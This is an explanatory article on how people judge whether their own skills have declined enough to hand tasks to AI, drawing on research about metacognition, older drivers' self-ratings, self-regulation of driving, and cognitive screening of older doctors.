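# How people decide when their own competence has fallen enough to delegate to AI

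## What does a person have to judge before handing a task to an AI?

Delegation means letting another person or a machine do a task or make a decision that one used to handle oneself. People have long delegated as their abilities changed. An older driver gives up the keys, a surgeon stops operating, and a widower lets his daughter pay the bills. People can now also delegate to artificial intelligence (AI), which can drive a car, read a scan or manage a portfolio, and may be better at the job next year.

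Handing over a task at the right time takes self-knowledge, which can fail along with the skill. People who wait too long make avoidable errors, sometimes harming others, while those who delegate too early lose independence and often the practice that maintained the skill. Relatives, employers and software designers may also want to pressure someone into the decision, which raises an ethical concern. Paternalism is interfering with a person's choice for their own good without their consent, whereas supported decision-making is helping them understand, weigh and express a choice that remains theirs.

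A person has to estimate how often they now get the task wrong, how often the AI would, how serious an error would be, and what they would lose by no longer doing the task.

### Competence, and knowing one's own

Competence is how reliably a person can do a given task now, so it is measured by performance, not by reputation or past record. After thirty good years, a cardiologist may still read electrocardiograms well but no longer be able to use a catheter safely.

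AI makes competence harder to see. Koch (2026) points out in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* that novices' essays used to show their inexperience, but novices can now use AI to hand in work that looks like an expert's. People who judge themselves by what they produce with AI will miss any decline in their own skill that the AI makes up for.

Metacognition is the monitoring and judging of one's own thinking and performance. It matters in practice because people who do not realise that their vision, hearing or memory is failing cannot correct for it (Fleming, 2024, *Metacognition and Confidence*). One measure of how well metacognition works is calibration, which is how closely a person's confidence matches how often they are right or how well they perform. For example, if a well-calibrated person makes many judgements with 70% confidence, about 70% of them will be right.

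Fleming distinguishes calibration, how closely a person's confidence matches their overall accuracy, from sensitivity, how much their confidence rises when they are right and drops when they are wrong. A doctor who is "90% sure" of every diagnosis and right nine times in ten is perfectly calibrated, but she can't tell from her confidence which diagnoses are wrong. Calibration is enough for deciding whether to give up a task altogether, but deciding which difficult cases to pass on also takes sensitivity.

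Some people cannot judge whether their competence has fallen, because brain disease or injury has left them unaware of their impairment, a condition called anosognosia. Pia, Amador and colleagues (2026), in *Anosognosia in neurological and psychiatric disorders*, trace the term from Babinski, who described patients unaware of their neurological deficits, to its present use, which includes dementia, schizophrenia and anorexia. *The association between anosognosia and neuropsychiatric symptoms in neurodegenerative dementias* reports that estimates for people with Alzheimer's dementia vary from 20% to 80%, probably because studies differ in method and in how ill their patients were. *Understanding illness awareness in Alzheimer's disease* notes that poor self-awareness is broader than anosognosia and also includes psychological processes such as denial. A person in denial may still respond to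 an argument, but a person with anosognosia lacks the means to notice the impairment.

The error can also go in the opposite direction within the same illness. *Trajectories of Self-Awareness Across the Alzheimer's Disease Spectrum* (Tsouvala, Moraitou and colleagues, 2026) reviews 42 studies. In the earliest stage, people tend to report more difficulty than tests can find. Later they rate themselves above their test results, and some develop anosognosia, in which they are unaware of their impairment. Most of these studies compared different people at different stages instead of following the same people over time, and the pattern was not uniform. People who report difficulty early do face a higher risk of real decline later, so their complaints are more than worry.

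### Four ways competence can fall

The most familiar way to lose competence is through slow ageing or disease, though ageing alone may reduce skills less than people assume. Hanushek, Kinne and colleagues (2025), in *Age and cognitive skills*, used tests that more than 3,000 German adults took twice, three and a half years apart. Average literacy peaked at 46 and numeracy at 41. Average scores began to decline in the mid-thirties among workers who used these skills less than the median, but did not decline up to 65, the oldest age in the data, among those who used them more. The study did not assign anyone to use their skills more, so part of the link may arise because people use their skills less as those skills fade.

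Disuse can erode skill much faster. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) pooled 457 reports on skills that involve movement and found that people who stopped practising lost half of their training gains after about 6.5 months when measured by accuracy, and after about 13 months when measured by speed. People who judge their skill by their speed will therefore tend to notice the decline late. When people stop practising because a machine now does the work, the loss is called deskilling.

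Competence can also drop for a few hours or days because of fatigue, drink, medication or a passing illness. *Healthcare staff fatigue* reports that after 17 hours awake, people react about as slowly as they would at the legal alcohol limit for driving in most western countries. *Cognitive Framework for Aircraft Piloting* puts the start of measurable decline in pilots at roughly 18 to 21 hours awake, with working memory declining before flight performance. In *The Effect of Sleep Loss on Retrospective Metacognitive Judgements*, Sundelin, Jemstedt and colleagues (2025) tested whether sleep-deprived people can judge their own performance. They kept half of 182 healthy volunteers awake for a night, gave everyone five cognitive tests the next day, and checked whether people's ratings of their performance put them on the correct side of the median. The ratings were correct 55% of the time in the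 sleepless group and 59% in the rested group, compared with 50% by chance. People therefore judged their performance poorly even when rested, and sleep loss made this only slightly worse. Because this kind of impairment passes, someone too tired to drive tonight can hand over that drive without giving up driving.

A person can also decline relative to the machine, when their skill stays the same but the machine improves. They can't detect this from their own performance alone. They may correctly say they are as good as they ever were and still be the worse choice for the job.

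### Full and supervised handover

In a full handover, the person has no duty to watch or step in, like a passenger in a driverless taxi. In a supervised handover, the person must watch the machine and take over when it fails, as with cars that steer themselves while the driver stays responsible.

Supervising an AI is less safe than it looks for someone whose skill is slipping, because they need that skill both to notice the AI's errors and to correct them. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task alone, delegate it unchecked, or delegate it and check the result. With checking, the task comes out right if the AI gets it right, or if the AI gets it wrong and the worker notices and then does it correctly.

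Suppose an AI fails once in 100 tasks, and its supervisor does the task correctly 98% of the time. If the supervisor notices half of the failures, the combined failure rate falls from 1% to about 0.5%. If they notice one failure in ten, it falls only to 0.9%, so their attention achieves very little. The model also overestimates the benefit of supervision, because it leaves out cases where the supervisor overrules an AI that was right.

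Huang and colleagues apply the model to one clinician from a data set on reading X-rays, counting a case as a success when all 14 findings match the experts' labels. Of 38 cases, the clinician alone succeeded in about 17, the AI alone in 14, and the clinician with the AI in 15. Working with the AI took a third less time. They use the model to estimate that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors. The exercise is only an illustration, and differences of one to three cases are too small to support conclusions about clinicians, but it shows that someone can outperform the AI and still catch few of its errors.

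In the same model, the choice between working alone, delegating without checking the AI's work and delegating with checks changes abruptly at certain thresholds, so two workers who differ only slightly in how well they catch errors can work in quite different ways.

Skill also changes after the handover. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models skill as growing with practice and decaying without it, while reliance on the AI rises whenever the AI does better than the person. People in this model drift towards either high skill with little delegation or low skill with nearly total delegation. A more capable AI widens the range of starting points that lead to low skill. The result is mathematical, and Huang and Vishnoi did not fit the model to real people. If it is even roughly right, handing a task to an AI under supervision erodes the skill a person needs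 to supervise it.

### The delegation rule

A simple rule for full handover puts the four estimates together. A person should delegate when

> (own error rate − AI's error rate) × loss per error > cost of handing over + value placed on doing the task oneself

The bracket is the share of decisions the person would get wrong and the AI would get right, minus the share where the reverse is true. Multiplying it by the loss per error gives the expected saving per decision. The right side is the fees and trouble of handing over the task, plus whatever the person would pay to keep it.

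In an invented example, someone makes one important financial decision a year. An error costs 10,000, the AI errs 1% of the time, and the cost of handing over the decision and the value the person places on control total 100. Delegating is worthwhile once it reduces the expected cost of errors by more than 100, which happens when the person's own error rate exceeds 2%, one percentage point above the AI's. The person's error rate starts at 1% and rises by 0.25 percentage points a year, so it reaches 2% after four years.

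| Year | True error rate | Expected saving from delegating | Saving minus the 100 | Error rate as seen by someone who perceives half the decline | Error rate as seen by someone who perceives double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0 | −100 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 1.5% | 50 | −50 | 1.25% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 2.0% | 100 | 0 | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| 6 | 2.5% | 150 | 50 | 1.75% | 4.0% |
| 8 | 3.0% | 200 | 100 | 2.0% | 5.0% |

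The right time to delegate is year 4. A person who perceives half of their decline waits until year 8, and one who perceives twice the actual decline delegates in year 2. If each decision falls in the middle of its year, the total loss is about 200 for delegating late and about 50 for delegating early.

Being late is not worse than being early as such: two years late would also cost 50. The difference comes from the timing. Seeing half the decline delays the handover by four years, while seeing double brings it forward by only two, and the cost grows with the square of the error in time. Giving up too early also has a ceiling. Even someone who hands over on the first day wastes no more than 200, whereas for someone who never does, the yearly loss keeps climbing and reaches 400 in year 20. (These sums price control at a fixed amount and ignore any skill lost on the way, so they flatter the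 early handover.)

In this example, the person would struggle to detect their decline from experience. Their true error rate triples between year 0 and year 8, but with one decision a year, there is about an 85% chance that they make no errors in that time. They could be four years past the threshold for delegating without having made a mistake.

The threshold for handing over depends heavily on the stakes. If an error cost 100,000, a gap of a tenth of a point would be enough, and the person should hand over after about five months. If it cost 1,000, they could carry on for 40 years. One person can therefore be right to give up some decisions and keep others of the same type. Drivers do something like this, which researchers call self-regulation, when they perceive limits in themselves and cut back, for instance by avoiding night driving.

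Now suppose the person always errs 2% of the time, while the AI starts at 2% and improves by a quarter of a point a year. In year 4 the AI reaches 1%, and this relative decline of one point brings the person to the same threshold as before. But someone who stays at 1% never has a reason to delegate, because even a flawless AI would save only 100 per decision, which just matches the cost.

### Decline as a risk to plan for

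The example assumes that competence declines steadily. Mazzonna, Orsenigo and Peracchi (2026), in *Cognitive Decline and Financial Decision-Making*, treat decline as uncertain and ask what an older investor should do beforehand. The investor could hand over to a human financial adviser, but the same reasoning applies to an AI.

The investor in the model divides savings between a safe asset and a risky one. Before choosing, the investor can spend time and money on research, which makes a private signal about how the risky asset will perform more precise. With probability p, the investor suffers a cognitive shock that makes the signal less precise than it would have been without research. An adviser has his own signal, which the shock does not affect, and charges a fixed fee plus a percentage of the investor's wealth.

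The investor compares the value of managing alone, Vs, with the value of delegating, Vd, and chooses the higher, so V = max{Vd, Vs}. The probability of decline, p, affects only Vs. An "unaware" investor, who underestimates p, therefore overestimates the value of managing alone but values delegation correctly. If delegation is best at the true probability but not at the perceived one, the investor wrongly keeps control. Unaware investors also hold a larger share of their wealth in the risky asset, so the mistake harms their investment choices too.

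This investor misjudges their future competence. A person can judge their competence accurately today and still keep control for too long, because they think others will decline but they won't. The model leaves out the pleasure or pride of managing one's own money, so every failure to delegate in it comes from fees or misjudgement. The paper also reports a survey experiment on whether showing investors their own memory scores changes their plans.

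### What the rule leaves out

The rule assigns a value to control, which works for someone who simply prefers to keep some control over their money. It fits badly where doing the task is the point. A grandfather who cooks Sunday lunch, or a woman who writes her own letters to a friend, gains nothing from a lower error rate if somebody else does the task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) lists features of a task to weigh before delegating, including subjectivity (the extent to which success is a matter of preference), how easily one can check the result, and whether one can undo its effects. The rule omits the last two, which matter to someone who may have misjudged when to delegate.

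The rule also leaves out any losses to other people that the decider doesn't count. If the person in the example bore only 2,000 of the 10,000 loss per error and ignored the rest, their threshold would rise to 6% and they would carry on doing the task themselves until year 20. Ignoring other people's losses can also lead to too much delegation. Huang and colleagues give the worker and the employer separate gains and losses, and find that a perfectly rational worker may delegate without enough checking, which saves the worker effort but leaves the employer worse off than before the AI arrived. The worker remains answerable for the result in either case.

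The rule also depends on knowing the AI's 1% error rate. Uncertainty about that figure makes no difference to someone who cares only about expected losses. If they think 0.5% and 1.5% are equally likely, they should act as if the rate were 1%. Few people treat high stakes that way. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), where "jagged" means that an AI's reliability varies sharply from task to task, describes organisations that delegate only where a pessimistic estimate of the error is still acceptable. If the person in the example did the same and planned for an AI error rate of 2%, their own threshold would become 3% and they would hand over in year 8. The person who sees only half of their own decline hands over in the same year, so an onlooker could not tell from the timing whether someone was being cautious or underestimating their decline.

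People are also slow to learn how accurate an AI is. Participants in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) revised their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as the evidence warranted. That would delay delegation most in cases of relative decline, where the person's ability stays the same and only the AI improves. Accuracy may not be the only concern. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) also considers uncertainty about whether the AI pursues what the person wants, and finds that delegating every decision without exception would require near-perfect agreement in values. A single task with a clear right answer requires less agreement, because an error rate measured against the person's own goals already includes most of that risk.

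## How well do older drivers judge their own driving?

Driving is one of the few everyday skills for which researchers can check people's self-assessments directly, by having an examiner ride along. Studies since the 1990s have mostly found little connection between how well older people think they drive and how well they actually drive. The share of healthy older drivers classified as overestimating their ability ranges from 12% to 53%, partly because studies define overestimation differently.

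### Self-ratings against road tests

*Not all older adults have insight into their driving abilities* (Wood, Lacherez and Anstey, 2012) reports a study of 270 Australians aged 70 to 88, recruited through the electoral roll. Each took a standardised road test and rated their own driving. The assessors judged 47 drivers (17%) potentially unsafe, and 66% of those drivers rated their own driving as good to excellent. Drivers who made errors so serious that the instructor had to take control of the car rated themselves no lower than the others did.

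The participants also reported their crashes over the previous five years, and those who overrated themselves most were more likely to report one. Overconfidence may not explain this, because it was measured as the gap between a person's self-rating and their road test result. A bad driver with an ordinary opinion of themselves therefore counts as overconfident, and bad drivers may simply crash more. Self-reporting is probably a smaller problem, since an overconfident driver has more reason to forget a crash than to invent one. Still, the overconfident drivers who reported a crash had already had it when they gave themselves a good rating.

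Marottoli and Richardson (1998), in *Confidence in, and self-rating of, driving ability among older drivers*, interviewed 125 active drivers aged 77 and over in New Haven, Connecticut. All of them said they drove at least as well as the average person their age, and most said they drove better. Many may have been right, because people still driving at 77 have outlasted others who gave up because of illness or poor sight. But the study found no link between the ratings and about six years of crashes and traffic violations, or between the ratings and a road test that 35 of the drivers took. With only 35 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.33 to be statistically significant, so the road test could have missed a modest link. The ratings did track how much people drove.

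*Erfassung der subjektiven Wahrnehmung und Bewertung*, a German study, compared 40 older drivers' evaluations of themselves with a clinical assessment and an hour-long drive in which two instructors graded them on their mistakes. None of the three measures correlated much with the others. The clinicians' tests predicted performance on the drive about as badly as the drivers' own opinions did, though the group contained few weak drivers, which makes any correlation harder to find.

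One objection to all these comparisons is that people rate their everyday driving on roads they know, while the examiner marks them on an unfamiliar route. Schlueter, Horstmann and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Stroke survivors show an overestimation of their on-road driving performance* by asking people to mark the drive they had just finished. In Germany, 12 stroke survivors drove a set 18-kilometre route two and six months after their stroke, and 17 healthy older drivers drove it twice, also four months apart. An expert who did not know which drivers had had a stroke marked each drive from 1 (very good) to 6 (unsatisfactory), and the drivers marked themselves on the same scale.

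After the first drive, the survivors rated their own driving slightly better than the healthy drivers rated theirs (an average of 2.3 against 2.6, where lower is better), but the expert rated the survivors a full mark worse (3.1 against 2.1). The expert found four of the twelve survivors unfit to drive at two months and two of them unfit at six months, but no survivor considered themselves unfit at either point.

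The survivors had some insight into their driving. Those whom the expert rated lower also tended to rate themselves lower (a correlation of 0.62), though the survivors as a group rated themselves too generously. The sample was only 12 people and probably skewed towards confident drivers, since 13 of the 30 survivors who joined the study left early, some because they were afraid of the road test.

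### Where researchers draw the line

Schlueter's team counted a self-rating as accurate if it fell within half a mark of the expert's, and found that 47% of the 17 healthy drivers underestimated themselves. Two years earlier, the same research group had published a road study of 59 healthy older drivers in which a quarter overestimated themselves and nobody underestimated. Chance in the small sample, or some difference in the samples or the rating method, is a more likely explanation than a real change in how older German drivers judge themselves.

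| Drivers | Overestimated | Accurate | Underestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 108 Canadians, average age 80.6 | 53% | 29% | 19% |
| 59 healthy older drivers, 2023 | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| 17 healthy older drivers, 2025 (both drives) | 12% | 41% | 47% |
| 12 stroke survivors, two months after the stroke | 42% | 58% | 0% |
| The same survivors, six months after | 33% | 58% | 8% |

In the 2023 study, the overestimators drove worse on the test, did worse on cognitive tests related to driving, and drove less each year. They later had more near misses and minor accidents that were their own fault. Because these happened after the drivers rated themselves, they are better evidence than Wood's crash reports that overrating is associated with risk.

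The Canadian figures in the table come from *Personal and Clinical Factors Associated with Older Drivers' Self-Awareness of Driving Performance* (2020). Participants drove their own cars to two places they often visited, while two researchers followed in another vehicle and recorded their errors. The researchers rated the quarter of drivers with the fewest errors as good, the middle half as average and the quarter with the most errors as poor. They also split the drivers' self-ratings, which ran from 0 to 45, into low, middle and high bands, with cutoffs at 29 and 35. They counted anyone whose self-rating band was higher than their driving band as overestimating their driving.

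This method makes a high figure likely because only a quarter of the group can count as good, however well the group drives. If half of them rate themselves highly, at least a quarter of the group must be classed as overestimating. The method also counts both bad and average drivers as overestimators. Only one of the 17 people who gave themselves a low rating was in the worst quarter for driving, so roughly 26 of the 57 overestimators were among the worst drivers, and the other 31 or so were average drivers who thought they were good. The 53% therefore does not mean that half of older drivers are dangerously overconfident.

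Almost all the bad drivers in this group thought they drove fine. More surprisingly, 16 of the 17 people who thought they drove badly were average or better.

### An awkward result

Studies disagree on whether older drivers with slower mental processing tend to overestimate their driving. In the Canadian study, drivers with fewer illnesses and faster visual and motor processing, measured by how quickly they could join numbered dots in order, were more likely to overestimate themselves. Those with slower processing and more illnesses tended to underestimate themselves. Wood and colleagues had found that slower processing went with overestimation, as we would expect if people lose both the skill and the ability to notice its loss as the brain slows.

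The difference may come from the route. In Canada the drivers chose where to go, so someone who knew they were slowing down could take a quiet, familiar trip, drive carefully and make few errors despite rating themselves low. On a set route with an examiner, drivers can't choose an easier trip, so slow processing shows up as errors. The Canadian observers also counted bad habits, such as failing to signal on an empty residential street, which may be common among healthy, confident drivers.

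Another possibility is that people judge their driving by their health. Someone with arthritis, a heart condition and several prescriptions has reasons to suspect that their driving has suffered, while a fit 80-year-old has none. Judging this way would produce the Canadian pattern, and it would mislead anyone whose driving had declined but who still felt well.

Neither explanation covers brain disease. The Canadian study excluded people with neurodegenerative conditions, and half of its participants had a graduate degree. In the stroke study, the survivors who overrated themselves most at six months tended to do worse on tests of attention and mental flexibility. This fits the simple story, but with twelve people and many tests, some of those correlations will be due to chance. Both results can be right if healthy people judge their driving by how they feel and some people with brain damage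 can no longer tell when they are impaired.

A road test is also an imperfect measure of driving ability. *The trail making test as a screening instrument for driving performance* cites research on drivers aged 80 and over which found that those who failed a road test were 1.7 times as likely to have an injury crash in the next two years. That is roughly the extra risk of driving with 0.08% blood alcohol. Even so, 98.8% of those who failed had no such crash, so a driver who disagrees with the examiner will usually have no recent experience that would change their mind.

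### What drivers give up first

Few people go straight from driving everywhere to not driving. In between, they self-regulate. This can be strategic, such as deciding before a trip not to drive after dark, or tactical, such as leaving the radio alone while driving or keeping further back from the car in front.

The best data on both come from LongROAD, a US study that put GPS loggers in the cars of 2,990 drivers and followed them for up to five years. The drivers were 65 to 79 when they joined. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Does Older Adults’ Self-Regulation of Driving Improve Safety?* (2024) analyses 2,363 of them. About 81% used at least one form of strategic self-regulation. The most common was avoiding driving at night in bad weather (53%), followed by avoiding bad weather at any hour (42%) and avoiding night driving altogether (33%). Only about 10% avoided left turns and 8%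 avoided freeways.

Drivers themselves find these conditions unpleasant. The Australians in Wood's study named much the same ones when asked what they found difficult: driving into the sun, in the wet, at dusk or in the dark, and in unfamiliar areas. But the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Summary of LongROAD Research on Older Drivers* (2025) cites research showing that older drivers have particular trouble turning left across traffic. Drivers can easily notice glare and rain, but they may not realize they have misjudged a gap in oncoming cars until another driver brakes.

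The 2024 analysis counted a change in driving habits only if the driver made it because of a perceived limitation. By this stricter count, about 20% avoided rush hour, compared with 56% in an earlier LongROAD survey. Most rush-hour avoidance probably happens because retired people can drive at other times. The two figures for night driving are close (about 33% and 36%), so people who give it up mostly do so because they doubt their ability.

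### Do the right people cut back?

Older drivers judge their own driving accurately to some extent. In LongROAD, drivers with poorer contrast sensitivity, which makes it harder to pick out a grey car against a grey road, drove less at night. Those with poorer visual acuity stayed closer to home, and frail drivers cut back more than robust ones. HealthDay's *Declines in driving frequency complexity seen for drivers with mild cognitive impairment* (2025) describes a study that logged the trips of 298 older drivers for up to 40 months. The 56 with mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory or thinking that does not yet disrupt daily life, came to drive less often, less far and on simpler trips. GPS recorded the trips, so the finding doesn't depend on the drivers' own reports, but it cannot show whether the drivers chose to cut back or their relatives chose for them.

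Slower reactions to danger are harder to notice than failing eyes or weak legs. Horswill, Anstey and colleagues (2011), in *Older drivers' insight into their hazard perception ability*, showed 307 drivers aged 65 to 96 videos of traffic and timed how quickly they spotted hazards, then asked them how well they had done. Their self-ratings were unrelated to their response times. Older participants were slower but did not rate themselves lower. But the people who rated themselves poorly were the ones who said they restricted their driving.

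The central problem with self-regulation is that drivers act on their opinion of their own skill, and for hazard prediction that opinion is close to worthless. In *Do older drivers (65+) exhibit significant impairments in hazard prediction*, Salazar-Frías, Ortiz-Peregrina and colleagues showed 141 experienced drivers traffic videos that stopped just as a hazard began to develop, and asked them what would happen next. Drivers aged 65 to 85 did worst, especially in scenes with a second possible hazard to distract them, and scored about the same as inexperienced drivers in the team's earlier work.

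Some drivers recognise a danger and carry on anyway. *Self-Perception and the Relation to Actual Driving Abilities* cites a study of older people with impaired vision in which about 80% believed that avoiding certain situations would lower their risk of crashing, but 75% did not avoid them. Tsouvala, Katsouri and colleagues (2024), in *Metacognitive Awareness of Older Adult Drivers with Mild Cognitive Impairment*, cite a Greek survey of drivers with mild cognitive impairment. In it, 77% had cut the distance they drove and 53% avoided driving at night, but 84% still used highways and 77% still turned at difficult junctions. In their own telephone survey of 117 drivers with the condition, average confidence was 100 out of 120 among women and 106 among men. Nobody tested these drivers on the road, so some of that confidence may be justified. The survey also left out everyone who had already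 stopped driving.

The 2024 LongROAD analysis found that older drivers' restricting their own driving, whether a lot or a little, had no effect on hard braking or self-reported crashes. A few individual habits were linked to different outcomes. For example, 6.7% of drivers who made practice runs of a new route reported a crash in the past year, compared with 9.8% of the rest. But with 20 habits and three outcomes to compare, a few such differences will turn up by chance.

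The overall null result is hard to interpret. The analysis compared drivers per mile, so it left out one of the main ways that cutting back protects people, which is that they drive less. If weaker drivers restrict themselves just enough to match the crash rate of stronger drivers who don't, self-regulation will seem to have no effect even though it works. Hard braking is also a poor measure. Drivers at the rural New York site braked hard 54% less often than those in San Diego, probably more because of traffic than skill. The volunteers were healthy, so they had little decline to compensate for.

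AA New Zealand's *Older driver safety* (2023) reports that about three in ten New Zealand drivers aged 55 to 72 are anxious about driving, and that some of them may be limiting their driving for no good reason.

### What comes before stopping

In *Impact of driving cessation on health-related quality of life trajectories*, Mielenz, Jia and colleagues (2024) looked at 61 LongROAD participants who had stopped driving for good, two-thirds of them voluntarily. Only one gave a crash as the main reason. A third cited a specific medical condition, 14% their eyesight and 9% problems with mobility, while 5% said they had lost confidence in their driving and 3% mentioned their memory.

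So people usually stop driving because of an illness or physical limit that they can feel or a doctor has diagnosed, and rarely because they have concluded that they drive badly. The study probably overstates this pattern, because it is most likely to miss people who stop after a serious crash or when dementia sets in. Only 7.3% of the 40,806 people the researchers approached joined, after a screening test that excluded anyone with significant cognitive impairment, and about a third had dropped out by the fifth year.

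The reasons people give for stopping driving also depend on how researchers ask. *Driving as a Travel Option for Older Adults* uses an Irish survey of people aged 50 and over, in which 597 people who had stopped driving could tick as many reasons as they liked. The most common reason, ticked by 28%, was that they didn't want to drive any more. Only one person gave that reason in the American study. Someone who has found driving harder every winter may well say this, so the answer doesn't rule out a decline in skill.

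Other people could warn drivers who misjudge their own ability, but they seldom do so early. In LongROAD, 83% of drivers had not talked to anyone about their driving safety. 14% had talked to a relative and 5.5% to a doctor, and only 2.2% said that anyone had suggested in the past year that they limit their driving. Relatives started 60% of the conversations, usually over safety (65%) or health (22%), and less often after a crash or a traffic offence (15%). Drivers who had talked to someone rated their ability slightly lower than the others, at 5.65 against 5.95 out of 7, and reported more lapses. It isn't clear whether the conversations lowered their opinion of their driving or whether problems with their driving prompted the conversations.

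Advice seems to influence drivers more once they are cognitively impaired. *Adherence to driving cessation advice given to patients with cognitive impairment* compared 68 patients who had stopped driving with 104 who had not. Those who had stopped were more likely to have been advised to stop, both after a formal assessment of their fitness to drive and by authority figures. They were also older and more impaired, so the advice may have gone to people who were about to stop anyway. *Prevention of road crashes in older adults*, a paper on the family doctor's role, suggests that older people are generally reasonable about accepting a doctor's advice, and that relatives are often the first to notice a problem.

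Relatives and doctors can be wrong too. *Driving with a neurodegenerative disorder*, a review, reports that spouses of people with Alzheimer's disease tended to overrate their partners' driving, and that adult children's ratings matched actual driving better. A spouse may depend on the patient for lifts or may have grown used to the decline. In one study the review covers, a neurologist rated the driving of patients with Parkinson's or Alzheimer's disease at 8.0 on average, while a driving instructor rated it at 5.1. A formal road assessment avoids some of these errors, and it doesn't always lead to the person giving up driving. A 74-year-old man interviewed for *Development of a Web-Based Resource to Support Driving Safety in Older Adults* took one at his specialist's suggestion and was reassured that he could still drive safely.

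Whether older people stop driving depends partly on things other than skill. Moon and Park (2020), in *The Predictors of Driving Cessation among Older Drivers in Korea*, found that the odds of having stopped were 2.21 times as high among older people who lived in an area with a metro. *Health Status and Driving Among Community-Dwelling Older Adults* found that people diagnosed with depression were 3.64 times as likely to stop. Depressed people may stay at home, or losing the car may have made them depressed. In terms of the delegation rule, a metro makes handing over easier, and a good driverless taxi service would presumably do the same. More people would then stop in time, including many who still thought they drove well.

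## Do doctors notice when their skills slip?

On the whole, doctors don't judge their own skill much better than drivers do, even though they sit exams for years and work alongside people who do the same job.

*Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence* (Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues, 2006) reviews 17 studies that compared doctors' ratings of themselves with an outside measure, such as an exam, a supervisor's rating or an observed procedure. In 13 of the 20 comparisons these studies made, the self-ratings had little or no relation to the outside measure, or an inverse one. The other seven showed a positive association.

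One of those seven looks misclassified. It covered 55 Canadian primary care doctors, and according to the review's table, those who thought they were more sensitive to patients' emotions were less accurate at diagnosing depression and anxiety. Counting it with the failures would bring them to 14 and leave six in the other group.

Among 93 American clinicians who injected a simulated knee, those who were more confident did slightly worse (a correlation of −0.25). New Zealand family doctors' ratings of their own knowledge correlated at only about 0.2 with their scores on a true-false test. Doctors judged themselves more accurately in a narrow specialism. In a study of 414 American paediatricians and paediatric gynaecologists, those who called themselves skilled at recognising child sexual abuse agreed with an expert panel more often than the rest.

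Several of the studies found that the least skilled and the most confident doctors were the least accurate at judging themselves. This is partly arithmetic, as it was with the drivers, because a poor performer with an ordinary self-rating counts as overconfident. The pattern is still bad for patients, because the doctors with the most reason to hand over a task are the least likely to know it.

Eight of the 17 studies in the review looked only at trainees, and the comparisons show only how well doctors judge their skill at one moment. A doctor could misjudge their current skill and still notice it getting worse.

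### Surgeons and their own memory

One study came closer to testing whether surgeons notice cognitive change. Over six years, researchers gave computerised tests of attention, reaction time, visual learning and memory to 359 surgeons at the annual meetings of the American College of Surgeons. They also asked the surgeons about their practice and retirement plans, and whether they had noticed any change in their own thinking.

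Surgeons' scores fell with age on every test, although they reacted faster than most people their age. The changes they said they had noticed were not clearly related to their scores. But surgeons who reported a decline were more likely to have retired, so perceived decline may influence the decision to retire even though it is a poor guide to real decline. Retirement could also affect what surgeons report, if they notice lapses more once they have stopped working or see them as a good reason for having stopped.

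Of the 995 surgeons who completed the project's survey, three-quarters denied any recent change in their memory. Among those with no imminent plans to retire, 58% said they would base the decision to retire on their skill. Many surgeons therefore intend to rely on their own sense of decline, which was not a reliable guide in the tests.

The lack of a link between surgeons' perceived decline and their test scores is weaker evidence than it seems that they don't notice their skills slipping. A test score measures a surgeon's current ability, not how much it has declined. A surgeon who has gone from brilliant to good may correctly report a decline and still score well. The tests also measured attention and memory, and a surgeon might misjudge those but still know that their hands are slower.

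Older surgeons reported doing fewer and simpler operations, much as older drivers cut back on driving. But these changes were associated with age, not with any decline the surgeons perceived, so stamina, custom or fewer referrals may explain them better than self-knowledge does.

### What happened when Yale tested everyone

In 2016 Yale New Haven Hospital in Connecticut stopped relying on doctors to report their own decline. It began requiring medical staff aged 70 and over to take an eye examination and a set of cognitive tests if they wanted to renew their right to practise there. Undark's *Screening Older Doctors* (2020) says the tests cover memory, hand-eye coordination and how fast people process information.

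*Cognitive testing of older clinicians prior to recredentialing* (Cooney and Balcezak, 2020) reported results for the first 141 clinicians tested, 125 of whom were physicians. About 57% passed outright. Another 24% had small abnormalities and had to come back in a year. Eighteen people (12.7%) had deficits likely to impair their ability to practise independently. According to The Hospitalist, six of them retired and twelve agreed to work only under close supervision.

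Cooney told reporters that nobody had raised concerns with the hospital about any of the 18, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Yale study sheds light on cognitive abilities of physicians over 70*. Either 18 impaired clinicians had gone unnoticed, or the tests picked out some people whose work was fine. All 18 accepted a change, which favours the first explanation only slightly, because they may have feared losing their privileges altogether.

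The figures can't show how many doctors notice their own decline. Everyone tested had applied to keep working, so the sample left out any who had noticed a problem and retired.

Other hospitals have run similar programmes. KFF Health News' *When the Doctor Needs a Checkup* gives results for two of them.

| Programme | People screened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yale New Haven Hospital | 141 | 12.7% had deficits likely to impair independent practice, and all of them retired or accepted supervision |
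| Hartford HealthCare, Connecticut | 160 | 14.4% had some degree of cognitive impairment |
| UVA Health, Virginia | about 200 | Results significantly changed the practice or privileges of four people (about 2%) |

Doctors at Yale were about six times as likely to have to change their work as doctors at UVA. The hospitals probably use different thresholds, since it is hard to believe that Yale's older doctors were six times as likely to be impaired. Some doctors also retire to avoid the test, and these counts exclude them.

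*Physicians and Cognitive Decline* cites a much higher estimate, that as many as 28% of American doctors aged 70 and over with an active licence have mild cognitive impairment or dementia. Many doctors keep a licence after they stop seeing patients, which may explain some of the difference.

### Why colleagues don't report

Most national medical organisations in the United States recommend voluntary screening and reports from colleagues instead of compulsory tests. Thomas Gallagher, a doctor and bioethicist at the University of Washington, told KFF Health News that neither works well.

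The same article describes a case in which a colleague did act. A 78-year-old cancer surgeon had begun to hesitate during operations until assistants prompted him. His chief of surgery refused to sign off on his credentials unless he was assessed, and a two-day examination at Sinai Hospital in Baltimore found mild cognitive impairment. His hospital stopped him from operating, but he continued to see patients in the clinic.

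That outcome depended on a senior person learning of the problem and being willing to use their power. Senior doctors rarely watch one another work. The nurses and trainees who do watch are junior to the surgeon and may be punished for complaining. A good team also makes the problem harder to see, because an assistant who supplies the next step keeps the operation going. People therefore tend to report problems after something has gone wrong. Sinai has assessed only about 30 surgeons from around the country since 2015.

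### The case against testing

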